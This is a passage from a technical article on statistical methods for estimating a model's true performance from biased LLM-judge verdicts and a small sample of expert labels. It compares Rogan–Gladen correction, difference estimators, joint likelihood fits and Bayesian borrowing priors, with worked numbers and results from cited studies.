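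In simulations with a sensitivity of 0.9, a specificity of 0.7, 1,000 verdicts and 200 labels, the corrected interval's coverage stayed close to 95% across 21 true scores, with 10,000 repetitions each. Intervals from the raw pass rate almost never covered the true score, except at a few values where the judge's errors cancelled. On real votes for six Chatbot Arena models, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and a tenth of the votes as labels, the corrected intervals covered the human win rate in 95% to 99% of random splits and were between 0.18 and 0.27 wide.

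A method with good coverage can still give impossible estimates. The formula's estimate of the true score is negative whenever the judge's pass rate is below its estimated rate of passing bad outputs, and above 1 whenever the pass rate exceeds its estimated sensitivity. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (Ravikumar, 2026) reports negative estimates in an audit of four language models used as recommenders. A judge checked whether each recommended title was in the catalogue, and a person checked 201 of the titles. The judge classed between 0.6% and 2.7% of film recommendations as outside the catalogue. After the Rogan–Gladen correction, three of the four models' rates were below zero.

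Ravikumar blames the small number of labels, since only three of the checked films were really missing from the catalogue. The validation figures also imply that the judge wrongly rejected one of the 40 films that were in it, a false-alarm rate of 2.5%. That single error made the correction useless, because three of the raw rates were below 2.5% and became negative once the false alarms were subtracted. For toys sold on Amazon, where the person had found 41 missing titles, the correction changed the range of rates from 49–61% to 44–65%, which is plausible.

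A negative estimate is best read as a sign that there are too few labels to distinguish the true rate from the judge's false alarms. Rounding it up to zero makes it look plausible but adds no information.

### If the share of good outputs changes

The Rogan–Gladen estimator has one real advantage. Suppose the evaluator keeps the paired sample from the running example and uses the same judge on a new batch, of which only 40% is good. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, it will pass 0.90 × 0.40 + 0.40 × 0.60 = 60% of the new outputs. The methods then give very different answers:

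| Method | Estimate (true score 0.40) |
|---|---|
| Old expert labels alone | 0.70 |
| Tuned difference estimator | 0.62 |
| Difference estimator | 0.55 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.40 |

Sensitivity is a rate among good outputs, so it needn't change when there are fewer of them. The acceptance rates behind the tuned estimator do change. In the old sample, experts accepted 84% of the outputs that the judge passed. In the new batch, the judge passes 0.60 of all outputs but only 0.36 are both passed and good, so the acceptance rate falls to 60%. The judge bias also changes, from 5 points to 20. Lee and colleagues confirmed this pattern in simulations, where only Rogan–Gladen stayed unbiased when they held the true score at 0.5 and varied the share of good outputs in the labelled set from 0.25 to 0.75.

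This method still gives a wide interval. The standard error for the new batch is 0.079, because most of its outputs are bad and the old sample had only 60 bad outputs for estimating the specificity. The other methods would give much narrower intervals, but around the wrong number.

The correction depends on the judge's error rates staying fixed. That seems safe if the judge, its prompt and the type of output are the same, but a weaker model may make mistakes that are easier or harder to spot. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Calibration of Win Rate Estimation with LLM Evaluators*, found large differences between the two error rates when judges compared pairs of systems. With one of their prompts, Gemini 1.0 Pro agreed with the human choice 78% of the time when humans preferred one system, but only 53% of the time when they preferred the other. They attribute such differences to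 the gap in quality between the systems, since a judge recognises a win by the stronger system more easily than a win by the weaker one. If that is right, the error rates change with the true score, and the correction fails when the true score changes, which is when it should help.

Lee and colleagues suggest estimating separate error rates for groups such as short and long answers, and then combining the corrected scores. This deals with differences that the evaluator can observe, but each group needs its own labelled examples of good and bad outputs.

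### Choosing how many good and bad outputs to label

Because the two error rates contribute separately to the variance, the best mix of good and bad outputs may differ from the natural one. Lee and colleagues derive this rule for an accurate judge:

bad labels / good labels ≈ (1 / pass rate − 1) × √[(1 − c) / (1 − s)].

Their procedure starts with a small pilot, say ten outputs of each kind, to get rough error rates, and then divides the remaining budget by this rule. In simulations, it gave shorter intervals than an even split. For the running example, the ratio is 0.30 × 2 = 0.60, so 200 labels would ideally cover 75 bad and 125 good outputs. The standard error would be 0.050 instead of 0.051, and an even split would give 0.052.

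That gain is tiny and may not be achievable. Nobody knows whether an output is good until an expert has labelled it, and if 30% of outputs are bad, finding 75 bad ones takes about 250 labels on average. The rule is more useful when an evaluator already has a store of labelled outputs and only needs to run the judge on some of them. But once the evaluator has fixed the mix of good and bad outputs, the share of good outputs in the paired sample can't be used to estimate the true score, and the difference estimators are no longer valid.

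With more than two categories, a table of error rates replaces sensitivity and specificity. It gives the probability of every possible verdict for each true category, and inverting it corrects all the shares at once. Using 1,000 papers and 200 labels, Lee and colleagues simulated a judge of conference papers that used the middle of a six-point scale too often. The judge put 312 papers in "weak accept", where 250 belonged, and the correction lowered the count to 265 on average. However, their standard error over ten repetitions implies that a single corrected count would typically vary by about 37 papers. For "weak reject", the raw judge was off by only 22. Because six categories leave few labels for each error rate, Lee and colleagues suggest merging rare categories or restricting which errors the table allows.

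### Fitting all the unknowns at once

The Rogan–Gladen estimator uses the paired sample only to estimate the two error rates. It ignores that experts accepted 140 of the 200 outputs, which is direct evidence about the true score if the sample is random. Maximum likelihood estimation uses all the data. The *likelihood* is the probability of the observed data for given values of the unknowns, and the *maximum likelihood estimate* is the set of values that makes it largest.

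The running example has six kinds of observation:

| Observation | Count | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Good, passed | 126 | θs |
| Good, failed | 14 | θ(1 − s) |
| Bad, passed | 24 | (1 − θ)(1 − c) |
| Bad, failed | 36 | (1 − θ)c |
| Unlabelled, passed | 7,700 | θs + (1 − θ)(1 − c) |
| Unlabelled, failed | 2,300 | θ(1 − s) + (1 − θ)c |

The logarithm of the likelihood is the sum over all six rows of the count times the logarithm of the probability. Software can search for the values of θ, s and c that maximise it, but yes-or-no ratings make the search unnecessary, because three unknowns are enough to fit any two-by-two table of probabilities. The best fit therefore reproduces the pass rate from all 10,200 verdicts and the acceptance rates among passed and failed outputs. This gives a true score of 0.711, the same as the verdict-split estimate, with a sensitivity of 0.909 and a specificity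 of 0.574. The pass rates in the paired sample and the large set differ by two points, and the joint fit accounts for this by moving all three unknowns a little. Rogan–Gladen holds sensitivity at 0.90 and specificity at 0.60, so only the true score can change, and it moves by four points. Chen and colleagues proved that the joint fit has the same large-sample variance as the tuned difference estimator.

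If the evaluator changes the likelihood slightly, giving the paired sample its own share of good outputs separate from θ, the best fit is 0.74, the same as the Rogan–Gladen estimate. The original fit of 0.711 is better if the paired sample is a random sample of the outputs of interest, because ignoring its share of good outputs would then waste most of the information in the labels. Otherwise, 0.74 is better, because using that share would introduce a bias.

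### The joint posterior

The Bayesian version gives each unknown a prior and calculates a posterior for all three together. Suppose the priors are flat, which for a proportion means a Beta distribution with parameters 1 and 1. One simple way to do the calculation is by simulation:

1. Draw θ, s and c from their posteriors given the paired sample alone, which are Beta(141, 61), Beta(127, 15) and Beta(37, 25).
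2. Calculate the pass rate that these three values imply.
3. Keep the draw with a probability proportional to the chance of 7,700 passes in 10,000 at that pass rate.
4. Repeat until several thousand draws remain.

The remaining values of θ centre on 0.71, and 95% of them lie between about 0.66 and 0.76. They can't fall below 0 or above 1, because every draw starts as a proportion. With flat priors, this method gives nearly the same interval as the tuned estimator but needs more computation.

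The benefit comes from priors that aren't flat. An evaluator who has tested the judge on similar outputs can put those results into the priors for s and c. How much that could be worth follows from a formula in Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*. If the error rates were known exactly, the variance would be

[θ(1 − θ)/n] / [1 + (N/n)ρ²],

where ρ² is the squared correlation between labels and verdicts. In the running example this is 0.00105 / (1 + 50 × 0.28) = 0.00007, a standard error of 0.008 instead of 0.028. The 200 labels and 10,000 verdicts would then be worth 3,000 labels. Nearly all the uncertainty in the combined estimate therefore comes from not knowing how often the judge is wrong.

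Assuming the wrong error rates can also bias the estimate substantially. By the approximation in the same paper, overstating sensitivity by five points would lower the estimate by about 6.5 points, while overstating specificity by five points would raise it by 2.8. More verdicts would not reduce either error. Sensitivity matters more here because most of the outputs are good, but specificity would matter more if most were bad.

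### Bounding the error rates

Shen and colleagues compromise between treating the error rates as known and estimating them freely. Their method maximises the joint likelihood but restricts each error rate to the middle 75% of its posterior given the paired sample, starting from a flat prior. This range narrows as the number of labels grows.

In the running example, the bounds are roughly 0.86 to 0.92 for sensitivity and 0.53 to 0.67 for specificity. The joint fit lies inside both, so the method returns the same 0.711. The bounds change the estimate only in less typical samples, where the large set pulls the fitted error rates far from the observed ones.

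The tests measured the mean squared error of estimates made with small sets of human labels. One test estimated how often a small Qwen model misclassified toxic comments, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the judge. The other estimated the share of unsafe replies from the chatbot Alpaca-7B, with a 70-billion-parameter Llama judge. In both tests, the bounds reduced the error by up to about 9% compared with the tuned difference estimator, about the same benefit as 10% more labels. A version that grouped outputs by the judge's confidence and fitted separate error rates in each group reduced the error by up to 23% on the toxic comments and about 30% on the unsafe replies.

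The grouping therefore seems to be worth more than the bounds. Chen and colleagues showed that the unrestricted joint fit already has the smallest possible variance in large samples, so bounds made from the same labels can help only when labels are few. Shen and colleagues saw the largest gains in that case. Their theory covers only error rates fixed at a single assumed value. As they acknowledge, it does not cover ranges calculated from labels that are also used in the likelihood, so the experiments are the main evidence for the method.

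### How the estimators compare in tests

The most systematic comparison is the set of simulations by Chen and colleagues. Each simulated dataset had 2,000 outputs. The true score ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, sensitivity and specificity were each 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8, and experts labelled 1%, 5% or 10% of the outputs. For every combination, 1,000 repetitions measured the bias, coverage and width of 90% intervals. When the judge's two rates were equal, the results were as follows:

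| Method | Coverage | Interval width |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pass rate | Very poor unless errors cancelled | Too narrow |
| Rogan–Gladen | Often above 90% with few labels | 3 to 15 times the tuned width |
| Difference estimator | Close to 90% | About 1.5 to 2.2 times the tuned width |
| Joint maximum likelihood | Close to 90% | Slightly wider than tuned |
| Tuned difference estimator | Close to 90% | Narrowest |

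The order is what the theory predicts, but the penalty for Rogan–Gladen is strikingly large. At a sensitivity and specificity of 0.6, where J is 0.2, its intervals were about ten times as wide as the tuned ones. It was also noticeably biased with only 20 labels. Some of those samples contained about three good outputs, and the sensitivity estimated from them was typically off by 30 points.

The simulation with graded scores did not include Rogan–Gladen or the joint fit. True quality in that simulation was a continuous number and the judge sorted outputs into three categories, so "the share of good outputs that the judge passes" has no meaning. To write a likelihood, an evaluator would have to assume a distribution of quality within each category, an assumption the regression-based corrections don't require.

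The methods rank in the same order in the Chatbot Arena test, which uses real votes. In several comparisons, the intervals around the raw pass rate never covered the human win rate. The Rogan–Gladen intervals always covered it, but they were 0.76 to 0.96 wide, which is most of the range from 0 to 1. The joint fit and the tuned estimator both gave intervals 0.27 to 0.30 wide.

Even those intervals were slightly wider than the human votes alone would have given. There was little to gain because the judges' J was low. Chen and colleagues estimated it at between 0.14 and 0.46 on one set of labelled votes. By the large-sample formulas, judges like these could narrow the interval by only 1% to 10%, even with the best possible weight. Estimating the weight and the variance from only 40 to 50 labels can easily widen the interval by more than that. An evaluator in this position should report the human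 votes alone, or find a better judge before collecting more verdicts.

### Several judges and few labels

Gao and colleagues developed two Bayesian methods for estimating how often one system beats another. One of them, *Bayesian Win Rate Sampling*, applies the Rogan–Gladen formula by simulation. For each judge, it draws the sensitivity, specificity and raw win rate from their Beta posteriors 10,000 times and puts each set of draws into the formula. It then pools the results from all the judges and reports the mean or mode of the distribution.

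This carries the uncertainty about the error rates through to the result, but it has the same weaknesses as the formula. A draw can fall outside 0 to 1, and Gao and colleagues warn that the method becomes unstable when the raw win rate is incompatible with the estimated error rates. Pooling several judges' distributions doesn't make the answer more precise, because the mixture is on average at least as wide as the separate distributions.

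The other method, *Bayesian Dawid–Skene*, adapts a 1979 model for combining raters of unknown reliability. It estimates the true label of every output together with the judges' error rates. Agreement among most judges is evidence about an output's label, and a judge that often disagrees with the others gets a lower estimated accuracy. The model can therefore run without expert labels, as long as the prior assumes judges do better than chance. An evaluator can also supply some labels for the outputs being judged, or use labels from other systems to set the priors for the error rates.

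The table gives the average error, in percentage points, of the win rate estimated from the peak of the posterior. "Borrowed labels" come from comparisons between other systems.

| Dataset | Raw judges | Dawid–Skene, no labels | Dawid–Skene, borrowed labels | Win Rate Sampling, borrowed labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HANNA (stories) | 7.9 | 13.2 | 8.1 | 9.5 |
| OpenMEVA-MANS (stories) | 6.5 | 6.5 | 3.3 | 10.2 |
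| SummEval (summaries) | 16.7 | 12.3 | 11.0 | 11.2 |
| LLMBar (instructions) | 14.2 | 13.8 | – | – |
| LLMEval² (instructions) | 17.8 | 15.6 | – | – |
| MT-Bench (instructions) | 16.2 | 18.8 | – | – |

Without labels, the model made the estimate clearly worse on two datasets, and its errors were between 12 and 19 points on five of the six datasets. This is probably because it assumes the judges' errors are independent given the true label. On the first three datasets, the six judges were only two language models, GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, with three prompts each. When such judges make the same mistake, the model counts their agreement as evidence that they are right.

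Labels for the outputs being judged helped more. Gao and colleagues found that labelling about 30% of a dataset was generally enough for both methods to beat the raw judges, with one exception for Win Rate Sampling. Beating the raw judges is a weak test, though, because labels for a random 30% of the outputs already give an unbiased estimate on their own. The judges are worth including only if they improve on that estimate.

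### Modelling the people as well as the judge

The cheap ratings can also come from people. *Efficient Model Performance Evaluation Using a Combination of Expert and Crowd-sourced Labels* (Corbett-Davies, 2026) describes *Maven*, a hierarchical Bayesian model that combines scarce expert labels with plentiful ones from crowdworkers. In a hierarchical model, related unknowns share a common distribution, so data about one helps estimate the others. Maven estimates performance on yes-or-no tasks and uses the ranking of the evaluated model's scores instead of their raw values, which makes it less sensitive to how those scores are distributed. Its running time does not grow with the size of the dataset. In tests on simulated and real data, its estimates were less biased than those from crowd labels alone and varied less than those from expert labels alone. Meta uses it to measure models in production.

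When several groups of people supply ratings, the evaluator has to decide whose opinion defines the true score. *BayesJudge* (2026) gives every human rater a table of error rates and every language-model judge a preference for a position, then infers a consensus. On SummEval, combining both sources predicted a held-out expert's labels with 65.3% accuracy, compared with 59.5% for the judges alone and 43.7% for the other humans alone. But the other humans alone were better at predicting the labels of held-out crowdworkers, because the judges had moved the consensus towards the experts and away from the crowd. A model like this cannot determine which group is right, so it is safer to define quality by the expert label, as the running example does.

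A regression can describe the differences between graders without a table of error rates. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, model a score from 1 to 10 as a position on a hidden continuous scale:

position = baseline + grader effect + effect of the system being graded.

Estimated cut-points divide the scale into the ten scores. The grader effect measures how much stricter or more lenient the judge is than the expert. Further terms can capture whether a judge favors its own model family, favors long answers, or scores particular questions unusually. If there are several experts and several judges, each group has its own average, and estimates for graders with few ratings also use data from the rest of their group.

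All the worked examples use simulated data. In one, human and automated graders seemed to disagree strongly, but agreement rose substantially once the model adjusted for each grader's general strictness. The disagreement was therefore mostly a consistent shift, which an evaluator can correct, rather than noise. The examples show what the regression can diagnose, but they do not test whether it estimates a true score better than the other methods.

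The grader effect alone is not enough for that purpose. In the running example, a model with only a baseline and a grader effect would fit the experts' average as 0.70 and the judge's as 0.77. The grader effect would account for the whole difference, and the 10,000 verdicts would not change the estimate for the experts. The verdicts become useful only if the model also links the two ratings of the same output, for example with an effect for each output, so that it can estimate how well a pass predicts acceptance.

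## Using the judge's results as a prior for the expert labels

Bayesian methods let an evaluator take in one source of evidence at a time, using the posterior from each source as the prior for the next. The judge's 10,000 verdicts are cheap and usually arrive first, so an evaluator can use them to form a prior and then update it with the 200 expert labels. However, the most obvious way of forming that prior leads to a very precise but wrong estimate of the model's performance.

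### Updating with Beta distributions

For a proportion, updating is simple addition. A Beta distribution with parameters a and b describes a belief about the true score θ with a mean of a/(a + b). After k acceptances and m rejections, the posterior is Beta(a + k, b + m). Its standard deviation is

√[mean × (1 − mean) / (a + b + 1)],

so a + b works like the number of labels behind the belief.

With the flat prior, Beta(1, 1), the 140 acceptances and 60 rejections give Beta(141, 61). Its mean is 0.698 and its standard deviation is 0.032, nearly the same as the estimate from the expert labels alone. Updating on the labels in two batches would have given the same result.

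The judge's 7,700 passes and 2,300 failures update the flat prior to Beta(7,701, 2,301), which then serves as the prior for the expert labels. Updating on those labels gives Beta(7,841, 2,361), with a mean of 0.769 and a standard deviation of 0.004. The expert labels move the estimate by about 0.1 percentage points, and the experts would need to label 10,000 outputs for their labels to carry as much weight as the judge's. The result is the pooled average again, derived by Bayesian updating.

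Using the judge's results this way gives its verdicts the wrong likelihood. Adding each of the judge's passes to a treats a verdict as an expert label, which assumes that the judge passes an output with probability θ. With the error rates from the paired sample, that probability is 0.40 + 0.50θ. Putting the experts first doesn't fix this, since the same numbers get added.

A prior built from raw predictions can mislead even when it has no more weight than the labels. Choi and O'Hagan (2026), in *Supercharging Bayesian Inference with Reliable AI-Informed Priors*, estimated the 25th percentile of gene expression from data on 61,150 yeast DNA sequences. They built a prior from a model's predictions and gave it the same total weight as the 250 to 1,000 real measurements. The resulting 90% intervals almost never contained the true value. In a second test, on age and income in census data, coverage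 got worse as the number of real labels grew, because the prior's weight grew with it and the intervals narrowed around a centre that was still wrong.

### The power prior

One repair is to count each verdict as a fraction of a label. A *power prior* raises the likelihood of the earlier data to an exponent between 0 and 1:

prior for θ ∝ (likelihood of the verdicts)^exponent × initial prior.

In *From priors to performance*, a review of methods for borrowing from earlier data, Chen, Santos and colleagues (2026) note that an exponent of 1 gives ordinary sequential updating and an exponent of 0 ignores the earlier source. With an exponent between 0 and 1, the prior carries roughly as much weight as that fraction of the earlier observations. O'Hagan and Ročková (2025) describe the same construction for AI-predicted labels in *AI-Powered Bayesian Inference*.

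With an exponent of 0.01, the verdicts add 77 acceptances and 23 rejections, and the posterior is Beta(218, 84). The table shows this and other choices, with the posterior standard deviation after the ±.

| Exponent | Verdicts count as | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 labels | 0.698 ± 0.032 |
| 0.001 | 10 labels | 0.701 ± 0.031 |
| 0.01 | 100 labels | 0.722 ± 0.026 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 labels | 0.758 ± 0.012 |
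| 1 | 10,000 labels | 0.769 ± 0.004 |

The exponent reduces the judge's influence but doesn't correct its bias. At an exponent of 0.01, the judge supplies a third of the total weight, so a third of its bias ends up in the estimate. If the true score is 0.70, the 95% interval covers it about 98% of the time when the judge is unbiased and about 94% of the time when the bias is five points. Coverage drops to about 78% with a ten-point bias and to under 50% with a fifteen-point bias.

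The exponent also has to shrink as the judged set grows, because the extra verdicts repeat the same errors. With an exponent of 0.01, which suits 10,000 verdicts, a million verdicts would count as 10,000 labels and again outweigh the expert labels.

### A bias term

A more natural approach is to include the judge's bias in the model. Suppose the judge's long-run pass rate is θ + b, where the bias b has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.05. The evaluator then believes that the judge's pass rate is probably within five percentage points of the experts' and almost certainly within fifteen.

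The judge's average of 0.77 is now a measurement of θ with variance

0.05² + 0.77 × 0.23 / 10,000 = 0.00252.

A single expert label has a variance of about 0.21, so the judge's results are as informative as 0.21 / 0.00252, or about 83, expert labels. An unlimited number of verdicts from the judge would raise this only to 84. The expert labels alone became more accurate than a judge with a five-point bias at the same number, because both figures are θ(1 − θ) divided by the squared bias.

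Weighting each source by the inverse of its variance gives 0.721 ± 0.027. The same weighting failed earlier because the judge's variance included only sampling error. Here it also includes the bias the evaluator expects, which reduces the judge's weight from over 98% to 29%.

The estimate depends on the assumed standard deviation of 0.05, which published validations suggest is optimistic for an untested judge. The nine judge biases tabulated at the start, from chemistry, health and law, have a root mean square of about nine points. With a standard deviation of 0.09, the judge's results count for only as much as 26 expert labels, and the estimate is 0.708 ± 0.030. A prior based on these nine biases is easier to defend than one based on a round number, although nine hand-picked cases are weak evidence.

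### Priors that react to conflict

A fixed discount does not depend on how much the two sources disagree. If the judge had passed 90% of the large set, an evaluator would suspect the judge, but the bias term above would still give the judge's results 29% of the weight. Statisticians have developed two kinds of prior that adjust the discount to the level of disagreement.

The *commensurate prior* treats the size of the likely bias as unknown. Given the earlier source, the prior for θ is normal, with

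mean = the source's estimate, and variance = the source's own variance + 1/τ.

The *commensurability* τ measures how closely the two sources should agree. Fixing τ at 400 makes 1/τ equal to 0.05², which reproduces the bias term. The commensurate prior instead gives τ its own distribution, which the data update. For example, suppose the standard deviation of the bias is 0.01, 0.05 or 0.20, each with probability one third. The gap between 0.70 and 0.77 changes these probabilities to 22%, 51% and 28%. A gap of twenty points would put 98% of the probability on 0.20, and the judge's results would then have almost no influence on the estimate.

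The *robust mixture prior* combines an informative prior built from the earlier source with a vague one. Each starts with a chosen weight, and the weights then shift towards whichever prior better predicted the new data:

new weight of the informative prior = wA / [wA + (1 − w)B],

where w is the starting weight and A and B are the probabilities that the informative and the vague prior gave to the expert labels. Take the bias-term prior as the informative part, a flat prior as the vague part, and equal starting weights. The expert average of 0.70 is about 3.4 times as probable under the informative part, so its weight rises to 77%. If the judge had passed 90%, it would fall to 2%.

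| Use of the verdicts | Judge passes 77% | Judge passes 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 0.698 ± 0.032 | 0.698 ± 0.032 |
| Counted as labels | 0.769 ± 0.004 | 0.896 ± 0.003 |
| Power prior, exponent 0.01 | 0.722 ± 0.026 | 0.765 ± 0.024 |
| Bias term, standard deviation 0.05 | 0.721 ± 0.027 | 0.759 ± 0.027 |
| Commensurate prior | 0.724 ± 0.034 | 0.706 ± 0.033 |
| Robust mixture | 0.716 ± 0.030 | 0.701 ± 0.033 |

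The methods in the last two rows provide this protection but lose most of the benefit. With the judge at 77%, the commensurate prior leaves more uncertainty than the expert labels alone, because the data aren't enough to determine whether the judge is excellent or poor.

The informative part of a mixture prior still needs discounting. If it is the undiscounted Beta(7,701, 2,301), the posterior has two peaks, with about half its probability close to 0.769 and half spread around 0.698. Its mean is 0.733 and its standard deviation is 0.042. The evaluator would be undecided between a perfect judge and a useless one, when the judge is actually somewhere in between.

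### Who chooses the discount

These methods come mostly from clinical trials, where researchers may have a large trial in adults and a small one in children. *Comparison of Bayesian Methods for Extrapolation of Treatment Effects* (Fauvel, Tanniou and colleagues, 2025) compares them in simulations based on six such cases. In one, botox for stiff leg muscles, the estimated benefit on a clinical score was 0.20 in adults and 0.10 in children, each with a standard deviation of 0.10. The simulations counted a trial as a success if the probability of a benefit exceeded 97.5%. That probability is 84% with the children's data alone and 98% with full pooling. With a power prior, the trial succeeds only if the exponent is above about 0.82, so the conclusion depends on the exponent researchers choose.

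The analyst can fix the discount in advance, ideally from outside evidence such as earlier validations of the judge, or estimate it from the data. *Empirical Bayes* uses the exponent under which the expert labels were most probable. In the running example this is about 0.005, which makes the verdicts worth 47 labels and gives an estimate of 0.712. The *normalised power prior* gives the exponent its own prior and averages over the posterior. A uniform prior from 0 to 1 gives the verdicts much more weight here, even though it seems neutral. It leaves a probability of about 80% that the exponent is above 0.1, where the verdicts count as more than 1,000 labels, and the estimate is about 0.76.

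Two data-driven methods have given 0.71 and 0.76 from the same data. The data contain only one gap between judge and experts, and a gap of just over two standard errors gives little information about the exponent, so the result depends heavily on the exponent's prior. A uniform prior may be reasonable when the earlier trial is twice as large as the new one, but a judged set is often fifty times as large as the labelled sample.

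A third approach is to choose the discount that keeps an error rate at a set level. In trials, this is the *type I error rate*, the chance of declaring an effect that doesn't exist. For a model evaluation, it would be the chance of declaring that a model meets a performance threshold when it doesn't. In the simulations, the exponent for one method was set to hold this rate at 6.5%, compared with the usual 2.5%.

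Fauvel and colleagues fixed the adult results at their published values and simulated new children's trials, ranging from the size of the adult trial down to a sixth of it. They varied the *drift*, the gap between the true effect in children and the adult estimate, which plays the same role as judge bias. Borrowing generally raised both the chance of detecting a real effect (power) and the chance of a false alarm (type I error). When they compared each method with an ordinary test that had the same type I error, the differences in power were usually small, though some adaptive methods did clearly worse. Much of the apparent gain in power could therefore have been achieved without any adult data, by accepting more false alarms.

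Borrowing gave better results for estimation. It reduced the mean squared error when the sources agreed, but drift eroded this gain and could cut coverage substantially. No method was best on every measure, but commensurate priors with well-chosen settings had the best balance between gains and protection. The power prior with a fixed exponent was competitive, even though it doesn't adapt. *Test-then-pool*, which pools the sources if a significance test finds them compatible, often did badly.

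In these trials, the adults and children are different patients, so nobody can observe the drift for an individual. An evaluator, however, can measure the judge's bias directly by having experts and the judge rate the same output. The priors in the table above ignore that pairing and use only the two overall averages, so an evaluator with a paired sample has better options.

When borrowing is unavoidable, the discount on the borrowed data needs testing. In *A Practical Framework for Sensitivity Analysis in Externally Controlled Trials*, Gu, Guo and Zhang (2026) point out that regulators ask for such tests but give no template. The paper proposes eight analyses, including the result without borrowing, the effective number of observations each source contributes, results under other discounts, and the *tipping point*, which is the change in the outside data that would reverse the conclusion.

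Suppose the evaluator in the running example must show, with 97.5% probability, that the true score exceeds 0.65. The expert labels alone don't show this, because their interval starts at about 0.63. Adding the judge's results through a power prior with an exponent of 0.01 moves the start of the interval to 0.67, which meets the requirement. The evaluator could no longer draw this conclusion if the judge's pass rate fell from 0.77 to about 0.71. The paired sample suggests that the judge is five points too lenient, with a standard error of three points, so a six-point correction is plausible and the conclusion is fragile.

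### Making "posterior becomes prior" exact

The evaluator needs none of these discounts if the statistical model correctly describes how the judge's verdicts arise. The unknowns are then the true score and the judge's sensitivity and specificity, and the evaluator has to use their joint posterior as the prior for the expert labels.

Taking the paired sample first and then the 10,000 verdicts gives the joint posterior calculated earlier, with an estimate of about 0.71 ± 0.028.

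When the judge's verdicts come first, they establish little more than that the pass rate is close to 0.77. That rate could come from a true score of 0.77 with a perfect judge, a true score of 0.74 with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.60, or a true score of 0.50 with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.36. The posterior keeps all such values and rules out the rest. The paired sample then shows which of these combinations are plausible. The final answer is the same 0.71 ± 0.028, because both orders multiply the same prior by the same two likelihoods.

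The agreement fails if the evaluator carries forward only the curve for the true score, θ. Suppose the verdicts arrive in 100 batches of 100, and after each batch the evaluator keeps the new curve for θ but returns to the paired sample's distributions for sensitivity and specificity. Each batch is then treated as an independent test of the judge, although all the batches share the same uncertainty about its error rates. The final estimate is roughly 0.74 with a standard deviation of about 0.01, whereas processing the same verdicts in a single batch would have given the right answer.

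The other condition is that no output counts twice. An evaluator might correct the judge with the paired sample, take the tuned estimate of 0.711 ± 0.028 as the prior, and then add the 140 and 60 expert labels as new data. The standard deviation would fall to 0.021 even though the evaluator had added no new information.

Choi and O'Hagan faced this problem when they repaired their prior. They adjusted the model's predictions to match the real labels, then used the corrected predictions as the prior for those labels. Their theory assumes that the correction and the final update use separate labels. In practice, they recommend fitting the correction repeatedly on random resamples of the labels. This carries the correction's uncertainty into the result without giving up half the data. With this repair, coverage in the gene and census tests returned to about the intended 90%, and the intervals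 were about as good as those of the tuned difference estimator. The theory gives no exact guarantee, since an error in the correction can be about as large as the posterior's spread.

A correct model also gives poor verdicts little weight. *The RAT* (2026) presents a Bayesian model for evaluating systems that look up documents before they answer. One test added verdicts from GPT-4o-mini to 200 human-labelled samples. The judge often passed bad items, and large numbers of its verdicts could not replace even a modest amount of human labelling.

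### Past evidence about the judge

When the full posterior is passed on, past validations can serve as priors for the judge's error rates instead of for the true score. Suppose the same judge had earlier rated 400 similar outputs that also had expert labels, 280 good and 120 bad, with the same error rates as now. To be cautious, the evaluator counts each old output as half an observation. The estimate becomes 0.717 ± 0.025. Reaching that precision without a judge would take about 350 expert labels, compared with 276 for the estimate that didn't use the old validation, so the old validation saves about 70 new labels. It would save as many even if the old outputs had a very different share of good ones, provided the judge's error rates carried over.

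*BetaConform* (2025), first released as *Efficient MAP Estimation of LLM Judgment Performance with Prior Transfer* (2025), estimates how often a majority vote of several judge runs is wrong. An evaluator would still have to convert that error rate into a true score. Qu, Choi and colleagues assume that questions come in two kinds, easy ones that nearly every run gets right and hard ones that nearly every run gets wrong. This matches the two peaks they observed in real votes. It also explains why adding judges didn't make the vote more accurate, which it would have done if the judges' errors were independent.

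When the new dataset has few labels, BetaConform averages its fitted parameters with those from older datasets. The weight of each dataset is

log(number of labelled items) × (a factor that rises from 0 to 1 with the similarity of its texts to the new dataset's).

A separate language model measures the similarity. The logarithm limits the influence of large datasets, but an older dataset with 1,000 labels and near-identical texts still counts three times as much as a new one with 10 labels.

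Qu and colleagues tested this with 10 labels from each of 11 datasets. The table shows the average gap, in percentage points, between the vote's estimated and actual error rates.

| Judge | 10 labels alone | With older datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.8 | 11.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 12.9 | 11.2 |
| InternLM 2.5 20B | 11.4 | 10.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 13.0 | 13.6 |
| GPT-4 | 13.2 | 13.1 |

The best case, which the abstract gives as its example, was Llama on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, where the gap fell from 15.3 points to 3.4. But the older data made the estimate worse in 17 of the 55 combinations of judge and dataset. For GPT-3.5 on JudgeBench, a test of judges on pairs of answers, the gap grew from 8.2 points to 14.4.

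The similarity measure is probably the weak point, because it compares the texts of the questions, and two datasets can have similar texts even when one is much harder to judge. A few labels from the new dataset are better evidence of that difference than the wording of the questions. Even with the older data, a typical gap of 11 to 14 points is too large for correcting a pass rate, so this kind of transfer can supplement a paired sample but can't replace one.

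### Updating as results arrive

Some evaluations never finish, because new outputs, labels and verdicts keep coming in. *BayesJudge*, the model of human raters' error rates and judges' position preferences, handles such a stream with a sequential update. After each comparison of two answers,

new posterior for the raters and judges ∝ old posterior × probability of the new ratings,

where the probability averages over everything unknown about that particular comparison. What the model learns about a rater or judge carries forward, and what it learns about a single comparison does not. In this form the update is exact.

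The exact version is too slow for a long stream, so the software approximates it. For each comparison, it picks the most probable verdict and updates its record of each human rater as if that verdict were certain. This will tend to understate the uncertainty on close calls. In a simulated stream of 1,000 comparisons, the method still estimated the raters' error rates well and distinguished an unbiased judge from a biased one. It estimated the biased judge's position preference at 1.40, which means odds of about 16 to 1 in favour of the first answer when both are equally good. The judge has to see each pair in both orders for the method to estimate this preference, because with a single order, a preference for the first position looks the same as a better first answer.

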